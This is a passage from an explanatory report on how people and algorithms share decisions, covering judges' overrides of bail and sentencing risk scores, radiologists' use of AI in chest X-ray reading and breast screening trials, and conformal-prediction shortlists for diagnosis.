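A recommendation can also change decisions by shielding a judge from blame if the defendant reoffends. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2023) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommendations for leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps for this reason. But judges did not all follow the advice equally, and Albright found that the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew.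 According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier version of this research, on Kentucky, attributed the gap to judges in whiter counties following the advice more and to judges overriding low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

### Sentencing and goals other than accuracy

Judges may properly consider more than the risk of reoffending when sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that risk scores changed sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had other aims. For example, the working-paper version reports that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. It also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

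The researchers avoided much of the selective-labels problem by measuring the scores' overall effect on reoffending instead of assessing each override. But an overall effect can't separate judges' mistakes from their deliberate choices. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old may know that the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. Taking away her discretion might reduce crime, but it would also settle whether younger offenders deserve shorter sentences, which the score wasn't designed to determine.

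Other aims can't excuse every departure from the scores, though. According to the notice for a talk by Stevenson, published by HDSI (2021), a data-science initiative at Harvard, judges had explicit instructions that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population. Officials can also make a tool irrelevant by ignoring it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly disregard the sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. A right to override raised uptake in the forecasting experiments, but it did not get most Pennsylvania judges to use the tool.

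The opposite danger is that a score makes officials focus on risk at the expense of other values. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that better predictions may not lead to better decisions if this happens.

### Laypeople, risk scores and race

Experiments with past cases avoid the problem of missing outcomes but are less realistic. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) used only defendants whom courts had released, so each defendant's outcome was known. The results may not hold for people whom judges considered too risky to release. The 554 participants, recruited online, each read 25 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested. Some also saw a statistical tool's prediction, which was based on five facts from the profile, including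 age and prior arrests but not race or gender.

Participants earned more the closer they came to the truth, according to the formula

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for misconduct and 0 otherwise. People working alone averaged 0.756, people who saw the tool's prediction averaged 0.786, and the tool itself averaged 0.807. The tool helped the people, and the people's changes made the tool's predictions worse. The two kinds of field study ask different halves of this question. The Colorado trial compared people with and without a score, while the bail study compared people with the algorithm alone, so their opposite conclusions don't prove that social workers have better judgment than judges.

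Participants predicted a higher risk than the tool for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white ones. They predicted a lower risk for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white ones. Race had no significant link with these changes once the researchers controlled for other facts, such as criminal record. Participants seem to have raised their predictions because of prior arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. But race did directly affect how much the tool influenced participants. When the tool predicted a higher risk than people did unaided, it raised participants' predictions more for Black defendants, even allowing for their records. A tool that leaves out race can therefore still lead to racially uneven decisions once people adjust its output.

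Green and Chen then tested whether a different procedure would help, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In the bail part of the experiment, 1,156 people each judged 40 defendants. The last column below shows how much further, in percentage points, participants moved from the tool's prediction towards higher risk for Black defendants than for white ones.

| What participants saw | Average score | Racial gap in changes |
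|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | – |
| Profile and tool's prediction | 0.774 | 2.3 |
| Profile first, then the tool's prediction after they had made their own | 0.782 | 0.6 |
| Profile and tool's prediction, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 4.1 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | – |

Results were best on both measures when people had to commit to a prediction before seeing the tool's. Part of the gain came from practice, since seeing the tool's predictions on earlier cases seems to have improved people's first predictions on later ones.

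Telling people the outcome of each case made their predictions less accurate and more uneven, although earlier human–AI studies that gave feedback had tended to report better results. The outcome of a single case is always yes or no, and after seeing their first outcome, many participants started predicting 0% or 100%. Showing them average results over many similar cases might have taught them more.

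All these scores are poor. In this sample 32.3% of defendants misbehaved, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored 0.781, about the same as the best group of participants. Real judges know far more about defendants than these volunteers did, but the bail study shows that they still make similar errors.

### When discretion adds information

Officials who have information that a score lacks do not always make better decisions. Every bail judge could see the defendant and hear the arguments, and most still did worse than the algorithm. The hotline workers' information was more relevant to their decision, since each call concerned a particular child's situation that week, and the workers could check it against records.

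Officials can catch some kinds of scoring mistakes more easily than others. The Allegheny fault erased facts that workers could look up, so even an average worker had a good chance of noticing that a score was too low. A bail algorithm that works as intended makes its errors on people who look low-risk on the recorded facts but misbehave anyway, which only an unusually good judge can predict. Discretion may therefore be worth keeping as protection against faults, even where it slightly reduces accuracy when the algorithm is working properly. The bail study was not designed to measure this benefit.

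Discretion made decisions noisier or more biased when people counted the same criminal record twice, reacted to a shocking but unrelated case, or relied on demographic impressions. A court could try to reduce such errors by asking the judge to name the fact behind an override and showing her whether the score already includes that fact. None of these studies tested that rule, and judges might simply learn which reasons to write down.

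### Granting override rights by track record

If a tenth of judges improve on the algorithm, a court might let only those judges override it freely. Angelova and colleagues ask how to constrain the least skilled judges. Neither experience nor the frequency of overrides separated good judges from bad ones, so the obvious basis is a judge's track record, though that is difficult to measure.

If a court evaluated judges by counting misconduct among the people they release, a judge could improve her record by detaining anyone she had doubts about, because detained defendants can't add to the count. The court would need to compare judges at the same release rate, as the bail study did, which requires that the judges see similar defendants.

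It would also need many cases. The study's figures imply an average misconduct rate of about 16%. With 200 released defendants, a judge's observed rate would typically differ from her true rate by about 2.6 percentage points by chance, which is more than the average harm from overrides. Reducing this error to 1.2 points, half the average harm, would take about 930 released defendants, even if the court knew the algorithm's rate exactly.

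Suppose that 10 of 100 judges are better than the algorithm, and that a test passes 80% of them but also 10% of the others. Eight skilled judges would pass, along with nine of the others by luck. Those nine would keep making harmful overrides, now with official approval. That would still be better than letting all 90 do so, but the court would have to keep testing the judges who passed. Child-welfare agencies would find such testing even harder, because serious harm is rarer and, in Colorado, teams made the decisions.

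If a judge can no longer override the algorithm, the court could ask her to record what she would have decided. When she would have detained someone who is released on the algorithm's recommendation, the court would learn whether she was right. It couldn't learn this when she could overrule the recommendation and detain him. But defendants she would have released would now stay in jail if the algorithm recommended it, and the court would no longer see how they behaved after release. To observe both kinds of outcome, a court could make recommendations binding in a random sample of cases and advisory in the rest. That would mean jailing some people against a judge's view to collect data, and it could conflict with a legal right to human review.

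Requiring a second approval is a milder restriction. Allegheny already requires a supervisor's agreement to screen out the highest-scoring reports, and workers still screened out about a third of the reports labeled mandatory. A court could require a colleague's agreement only when a judge with a poor or short record wants to override. It could also allow overrides only in certain types of case, as the car-parts retailer might do for growing products, and pool the records of many judges to find the types where overrides help. Pooling would give the court enough cases much sooner, but the resulting rule would also restrict the few judges who do well in types of case where most do badly.

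## Breast screening: dividing cases between software and radiologists

Routing uses a rule to decide whether a person, the software or both will handle each case. A court would divide work in a similar way if it let judges override an algorithm only in certain types of case. With routing, people don't have to review every output, so they can spend their time on the cases where they add most. Breast-screening programmes have tried this on hundreds of thousands of women.

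### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

If radiologists made good use of software's predictions, a hospital could show them every prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether they do. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and give the probability that each patient had certain conditions. The researchers varied what the radiologists saw besides the X-ray: the software's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The software used only the X-ray, so the history was private information for the radiologists who saw it. The researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the history, as a stand-in for the truth.

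The software agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the participants did. When participants saw its predictions, their own probability estimates moved 18% closer to the software's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. So the radiologists' own knowledge and the software's predictions were both useful, but the radiologists failed to combine them.

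Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two with a formula for her odds, meaning the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(software's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The software's evidence is the factor by which a radiologist should multiply her odds when she sees its prediction, given what she has already seen. Someone who combined the information perfectly would give both the software's evidence (b) and her own view (d) a weight of 1. The best fit to the data is b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the software far too little weight relative to their own view. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people underweight AI advice.

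The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the prediction as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of patients have a condition and that a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the probability at 50%. For X-rays that look this suspicious, the software usually also predicts about 50%, but this time it predicts 30%. Her estimate should therefore fall to perhaps 40%. But 30% is well above the overall rate of 10%, so if she ignores the overlap, she will take it as further evidence of disease. At full weight, the prediction would then multiply her odds by 3.9. With a weight of 0.26, it multiplies them by 1.4, and her estimate rises to 59%.

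Underweighting alone would make predictions less useful but not harmful, because the radiologist would still move her assessment in the right direction. The second mistake can move it in the wrong direction. The researchers sorted the assessments by the expected effect of this second mistake and measured the effect of showing the prediction. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22 across the whole experiment.

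| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost zero, so the average showed no benefit. The software's predictions did harm mainly when they were uncertain, and helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent.

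The researchers did not register the belief model in advance, and another account of the radiologists' reasoning might fit equally well. The participants also had little time to learn the software, although they saw fifty example predictions before they began. Training or longer use might reduce both mistakes.

### Giving each case to a person or the software

A pooled analysis of experiments had already shown that people working with AI tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should decide each case, given the software's prediction. They weighed the cost of wrong decisions against $10 for each radiologist's reading. The calculation uses the accuracy they measured, so it holds even if the belief model is wrong.

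For airspace opacity, a common condition, the software should decide almost every case alone if a missed case costs less than $100. No matter how much a miss costs, radiologists should take part in no more than about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. The software did better than an assisted radiologist when it was confident, and unassisted radiologists did better than the software when it was unsure. Showing radiologists the prediction did not save them time, so there was rarely a reason to use both on the same case. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own information correctly, many more cases would go to both.

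The calculation covers one condition at a time. Ruling out one condition on a chest X-ray saves a radiologist little time, because they still have to check for everything else. Breast screening is a better fit, because radiologists are looking for one disease and most of the women screened don't have it.

A rule based on the software's own prediction can also miss cases in which the software is confident and wrong. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a way to search for groups of cases in which radiologists' judgments add information that leading X-ray algorithms lack. A hospital could send those cases to a radiologist however confident the software is, but it would first need records of both the radiologists' judgments and the software's predictions.

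### A routing rule for 10,000 screens

Many screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every woman's mammogram independently. A routing rule with two thresholds can replace it:

1. The software gives each screen a risk score.
2. If the score is below the lower threshold, one radiologist reads the screen.
3. If the score is above the lower threshold, two radiologists read it.
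4. If the score is also above the upper threshold, the software flags the suspicious area when the radiologists see nothing wrong.

In the invented example below, 80 of 10,000 women have a cancer that a perfect reader could find.

| Risk score | Screens | Cancers | Found by one reader | Found by two | Found by two with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 60% | 6,000 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Next 30% | 3,000 | 12 | 4 | 5 | – |
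| Next 8% | 800 | 20 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Top 2% | 200 | 44 | 34 | 38 | 42 |

The numbers are roughly realistic, though the benefit of the flags is a guess. In Danish data from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers and double reading caught 73.9%, compared with 65% and 75% here. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that the software gave its top score of 10 to 92.7% of cancers found at screening, 40.0% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), and 9.1% of screens with a negative result.

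| Rule | Readings | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for all, no flags | 20,000 | 60 | 20 |
| One reader for the lowest 60%, flags for the top 2% | 14,000 | 63 | 17 |
| One reader for the lowest 90%, flags for the top 2% | 11,000 | 62 | 18 |
| One reader for the lowest 98%, flags for the top 2% | 10,200 | 60 | 20 |
| One reader for the lowest 90%, flags for the top 10% | 11,000 | 64 | 16 |

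Suppose a programme starts with one reader for the lowest 90%. Moving the lower threshold down to 60% finds one more cancer but takes 3,000 more readings, or 50 hours at a minute each. Moving it up to 98% avoids 800 readings but misses two more cancers, which saves less than seven hours for each cancer missed. A programme willing to spend 20 hours of reading to find a cancer should therefore leave the threshold at 90%.

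Lowering the upper threshold to flag the top 10% of screens instead of the top 2% finds two more cancers with no extra readings. But another 800 screens could then be flagged, 780 of them from healthy women. More of these women may be called back for needless tests, and radiologists may start dismissing the flags.

Without flags, the 90% rule would find 58 cancers, two fewer than double reading. The single readings save the work but lose a little accuracy, which the flags more than make up for. A trial that introduces single readings and flags together can't show how much each contributes.

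The programme could go further and leave the lowest 60% unread. That would cut the readings from 11,000 to 5,000 and miss only one more cancer, but nobody would check the scans of the women the software had rated least likely to have cancer.

### The Swedish trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a similar rule. Its software scored screens from 1 to 10. One radiologist read screens scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas. Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* describes a case scored 10 in which the radiologists read the images first without the marks and then with them.

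*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading, then counted interval cancers over about two years.

| Outcome | With software | Double reading |
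|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled for more tests, first 80,033 women | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Recalled but had no cancer, first 80,033 women | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts in the first row come from Healthcare in Europe, and the recall figures come from an interim analysis that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the procedure reduced reading by 44%, with no significant rise in unnecessary recalls. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share of screens that went to one reader at about 90%, which would mean 110 readings per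 100 women instead of 200, about the same reduction. The radiologists' time may have fallen by less, because the screens that still needed two readers were the most suspicious ones.

The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse, and it only just did so, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. For 10,000 women, that means between about six fewer and three more.

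The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes more from extra cancers found at screening than from a fall in interval cancers. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, while the rates imply that interval cancers fell by only about 11, from 93 to 82. The software group had about 420 known cancers and the other group 355, although random assignment should have made these totals nearly equal. Chance may explain part of the difference. Most of the rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never.

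Finding a cancer one screening round earlier can spare a woman harsher treatment, but finding one that would never have troubled her leads to treatment she didn't need. Both raise sensitivity, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The position paper regards the extra cases as a real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The Norwegian data also suggest that the software can spot some cancers early, since 41.9% of the women with screen-detected cancer who had earlier mammograms already had a score of 10 at the previous round. A better test would be cancer rates at the women's next screening, which should be lower in the group screened with the software if it mostly found cancers early.

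Thresholds also need checking whenever the software changes. MASAI used version 1.7 of a commercial program. In a Norwegian comparison, that version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. After an update, the same rule would send more of these cancers to two readers. The update would not have helped with interval cancers, because about 45% of them got the top score from both versions.

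Software can also replace one of the two readers or act as a third. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist with the software found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The study also tried the software as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. A high score from the software sent the screen to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had suspected anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this was better than ordinary double reading, but it does not reduce the number of readings radiologists do.

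### The German safety net

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every screen, and each could choose each time whether to use a viewer with AI support. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used that viewer.

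The software tagged the least suspicious screens, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious, about 1.5%, it prepared an alert that the researchers call a safety net. The radiologist first read the screen without help, and the alert appeared only if she judged it clear. It showed her where to look again, and she could accept or reject it.

This order keeps the software from influencing her first judgment. People in Green and Chen's bail experiment did best when they had to commit to a prediction before seeing the tool's. An alert that appears only after a disagreement also interrupts her much less often than a prediction on every screen.

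In the AI group, the software selected 3,959 screens for the safety net, and radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 of them. They accepted 1,077 alerts, recalled 541 of those women and found 204 cancers, about one for every 11 alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed these cancers without the alerts. That is probably true of most of them, but the second reader might have caught some, and a radiologist who expects an alert may read less carefully the first time.

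Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Finding out how many of those women had cancer will take two to three years of follow-up because of the selective-labels problem.

The normal tag carries the opposite risk, that radiologists will trust it and miss a cancer. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-tagged screens in the AI group, and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The tag may have caused them to miss around 16 cancers, far fewer than the alerts helped to find. But this comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the radiologists in the two groups. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged screens, which doesn't suggest that they were simply accepting the tag.

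### What voluntary use does to the comparison

The two groups were hard to compare because radiologists could choose which viewer to use. Some read the screens tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because, for much of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another when colleagues met to discuss a case.

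Choices like these could make useful software look much worse than it is. Suppose the software has no effect, and radiologists find 0.2 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged screens and 13 per 1,000 others. If 80% of the AI group's screens are normal-tagged but only 40% of the control group's are, radiologists will find 2.8 cancers per 1,000 screens in the AI group and 7.9 in the control group. The actual shares were much closer, at 59% and 53%, but Eisemann and colleagues still had to change their planned analysis.

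The analysis gave the most weight to pairs of radiologists who had often worked both with and without the AI viewer, and it compared screens with the same tag.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

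After the adjustment, screening found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). One extra cancer per 1,000 women would be about 260 across the AI group, so the 204 found after an alert could account for most of the gain. The claim that recalls did not rise depends entirely on the adjustment, because the AI group had 16% more recalls before it.

The researchers checked for bias by applying the same method to a pretend intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, which they take to mean that no bias remained. But the plausible range ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't rule out a bias more than half as large as the gain they report. Any bias may also have made the benefit look smaller than it was. A radiologist who switched viewers because an image looked worrying would have moved a likely cancer into the control group, and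 the adjustment accounts only for the software's tag, not for what she saw.

MASAI's random assignment avoids this problem, so its similar result on detection makes PRAIM's more believable. Neither study rules out that some of the extra detection leads to unnecessary treatment. In PRAIM, the extra cancers included 0.6 cases per 1,000 women of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

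Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged screens. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer screens to read. The time saved would be closer to 45%, because radiologists already spent less time on normal-tagged screens, 39 seconds on average compared with 67 for the others. The estimate leaves out any cancers in normal-tagged screens that both the software and the radiologists missed. It also can't show whether radiologists would read as well if they rarely saw an ordinary healthy breast.

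### How willingly radiologists use the software

PRAIM can show whether radiologists would choose its procedure, whereas MASAI can't because its protocol fixed how they read each screen. In PRAIM, at least one of each woman's two radiologists used the AI viewer for 56% of the women, but both used it for only 23%, which makes about 40% of individual readings. This is a fairly low rate for software that the radiologists had agreed to try, although the missing zoom function may have put them off as much as any distrust of the predictions. They also seem to have used the viewer most readily for the screens where a radiologist was least needed.

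Better viewing tools might therefore raise uptake more than a right to adjust the output, which these radiologists already had in full. A programme could also make the routing rule compulsory, so that the number of readers no longer depended on each radiologist's opinion of the software. Radiologists could still ignore its alerts.

People can have a positive attitude toward software and still not use it well. In the chest X-ray experiment, only 16% of the participants surveyed thought the software was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice, yet on average they gained nothing from it. The researchers decided when participants saw predictions, so the experiment did not measure whether participants would have chosen to see them.

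Radiologists may become more willing to accept software's findings as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags scans that appear to show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year, though individuals still ranged from rejecting half to accepting nearly all.

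Experience with a model had the opposite effect in the 2015 forecasting experiments. A radiologist can check a flag against the scan, so she may learn when to believe it, whereas the forecasters had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. But rejections would also have fallen if radiologists had stopped checking. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the period, which left them less time to check each flag. Patient deaths did not change, but deaths are too crude a measure to show whether the flags radiologists stopped rejecting were correct.

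## Letting people choose only from a shortlist

With a shortlist, the algorithm removes the unlikely answers and the person chooses from those left, so both work on the same case, whereas routing divides the cases between them. A shortlist restricts the person much as a cap on numerical adjustments does, but it applies to answers that are categories, such as diagnoses. The algorithm has in effect decided the case if the list has only one answer, and the person decides alone if it has every answer.

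Physicians and nurses have tried lists of this kind for skin conditions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) mentions a Google tool that suggests a set of possible conditions from images and the patient's history. The paper cites a study by Jain and colleagues in which clinicians who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

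### How conformal prediction builds the list

Conformal prediction is a method for making lists that include the right answer a chosen share of the time. It starts from a classifier, a program that gives each possible answer, or label, a probability. It also needs held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the classifier. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, use this procedure:

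1. Choose α, the share of lists that may leave out the correct label.
2. Run the classifier on each of the m held-out cases. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

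Suppose a clinic has 99 held-out cases and sets α at 10%. Its threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the list keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.25. For a patient with a rash, the classifier gives eczema 0.55, psoriasis 0.30, ringworm 0.10 and a drug reaction 0.05. The doctor sees only eczema and psoriasis on the list.

The probability that the list includes the correct label, called its coverage, is on average at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), which for this clinic means between 90% and 91%. (The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal.) This is because, if the new patient is like the earlier ones, her score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 held-out scores, and the list includes the correct label in 90 of them. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate to achieve this coverage, but a poor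 one will produce longer lists.

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) lists the formal version of this condition, exchangeability, as the only assumption. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling the old and new ones together would not change their joint probability. This may no longer hold if a clinic buys a different camera or starts treating children.

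Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that when a list at 95% confidence names two diseases, the patient has one of them with 95% probability, but that claims too much for any particular list. If the classifier's probabilities for the rash are right, the list of eczema and psoriasis has an 85% chance of including the true diagnosis, rather than the average of 90%. The average can also hide differences between groups. If 80% of patients have light skin and their lists are right 95% of the time, lists for everyone else could be right only 70% of the time and the clinic would still reach 90%. The clinic can address this by calibrating each group separately. *Conformal Risk Prediction* reports that this preserved coverage across demographic groups in a study of skin images by Lu and colleagues.

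The guarantee also averages over every batch of held-out cases the clinic might have collected. With 99 cases, the true coverage of the threshold it uses will typically be about 3 percentage points away from 90%, and with 999 cases, about 1 point away. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few held-out cases because the usual guarantee applies to a batch of any size.

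### How long the list should be

A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but the doctor is less likely to pick it out. The table shows this for the patient with the rash, assuming the classifier's probabilities are correct. It uses invented figures for the doctor's chance of picking the right label when it is on the list. The last two columns use two extreme cases from *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025): an expert who always recognises the right label if it is there, and someone who picks from the list at random.

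| Labels on the list | Truth is on the list | Doctor picks it if it is there | Doctor is right | Perfect expert is right | Random guesser is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 85% | 90% | 76.5% | 85% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 74.1% | 95% | 31.7% |
| 4 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 25% |

The doctor is most accurate with a shortlist of two labels, which lets her beat both the classifier's accuracy of 55% and her own unaided accuracy of 70%. The perfect expert should have no shortlist, and the random guesser should accept the classifier's first choice.

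So a designer can't use a coverage guarantee to determine which threshold leads to the best decisions. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this criticism in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, where they call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky". The designer has to find out how well people choose from lists of different lengths.

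In 2022, Straitouri and colleagues estimated this from the labels that people confuse when they work without a list. Their simulations suggested that a well-chosen threshold could cut an expert's errors by about 80%. But the simulated experts followed the researchers' own model of choice, so the figure shows what would happen if real people chose the same way.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) dropped the 2022 model and searched for the threshold using real people's answers. They assumed that anyone who picks the right label from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still included it. If so, one answer shows what would have happened under many other thresholds. With 120 possible thresholds, about seven answers are enough to learn something about every one. Nobody can verify the assumption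 for an individual, because a person can't see the same case for the first time twice. On average, though, participants chose better from shorter lists that included the right label, except on very easy cases. The thresholds from this search also led to higher accuracy than the one from the 2022 model.

The difficulty of choosing from a list depends on which labels it contains as well as how many. "Cat or truck" is an easier choice than "cat or dog", although both lists have two labels. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the lists that would make people most accurate, instead of tuning only the threshold, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*.

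### Strict and lenient lists

A strict shortlist requires people to choose one of its answers, while a lenient one only recommends them and lets people give a different answer. The lenient version looks safer because people can still give the correct answer when the list omits it.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared a strict and a lenient version of the shortlist. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the list unless it was empty, in which case they could use any label. The lenient version added an "Other" option that opened up the remaining labels. The 2,751 participants, recruited online, made 194,407 choices about 1,200 photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or an oven. The photographs came from a collection by Steyvers and colleagues, who had added noise that makes them harder to recognise. Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the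 time and the classifier 84.8%.

People were more accurate with the strict lists at every threshold that gave competitive results. The paper shows this comparison in a graph and doesn't give the two accuracies as numbers.

Letting people choose a label outside the list can reduce accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 lists include the right label. If people find the right answer outside the list in 40% of the other 50 cases, the lenient version gains 20 correct answers. That gain disappears if, in just over 2% of the 950 cases, people reject a list from which they would have chosen the right label. As the lists become more accurate, people must be better at judging when to reject them for this freedom to improve accuracy.

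Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer evidence for a similar explanation. With lenient lists, people who failed when the list contained the correct label consistently outnumbered people who succeeded when it didn't. This count overstates the harm of leniency, because some of those who failed had picked a wrong label from the list and would have failed under the strict version too. The direct comparison of accuracy doesn't have this problem.

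The participants were not experts, and they saw the same photograph as the classifier. They could notice shapes that the classifier had missed, but they had no other information about the case. A doctor who has talked to the patient might have better reasons to choose an answer outside the list, so this result isn't enough to decide whether clinics should restrict doctors to a shortlist.

### Narrowing the choices in a wildfire game

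In many jobs, each decision changes the situation for the next one. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested strict lists in such a task, a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from burning tiles to healthy neighbours. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ends.

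An AI agent, trained on 150,000 games, rates every burning tile. The system rescales the ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then lets the player choose only tiles rated within ε of the best. If the ratings are 1.00, 0.95, 0.60 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves two tiles to choose from. An ε of 0 leaves only the AI's choice, and an ε of 1 leaves every burning tile.

The correct moves in the game aren't known, so these lists have no coverage guarantee, and the researchers had to find the best ε by watching people play. To make this easier, they added a small random boost to the rating of every tile except the best. Otherwise, a slight change in ε could suddenly add a tile to many lists. The boost makes average results change gradually with ε, so a search can discard whole ranges of ε after testing a few values.

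In the study, 1,600 people recruited online played 16,000 games with randomly assigned values of ε. At the best value, players did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The percentages presumably refer to tiles lost, since the study counted tiles that caught fire. If so, the AI alone already lost about 28% fewer tiles than unrestricted players, and adding a person would save about one more tile in a game where the AI alone lost 40.

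The gain over the AI may also be slightly inflated. The reported p-value of 0.01 is for values of ε between 0.08 and 0.12, which did best out of about 40 tested. The best of many noisy averages tends to look better than it is. But several values of ε beat the AI, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

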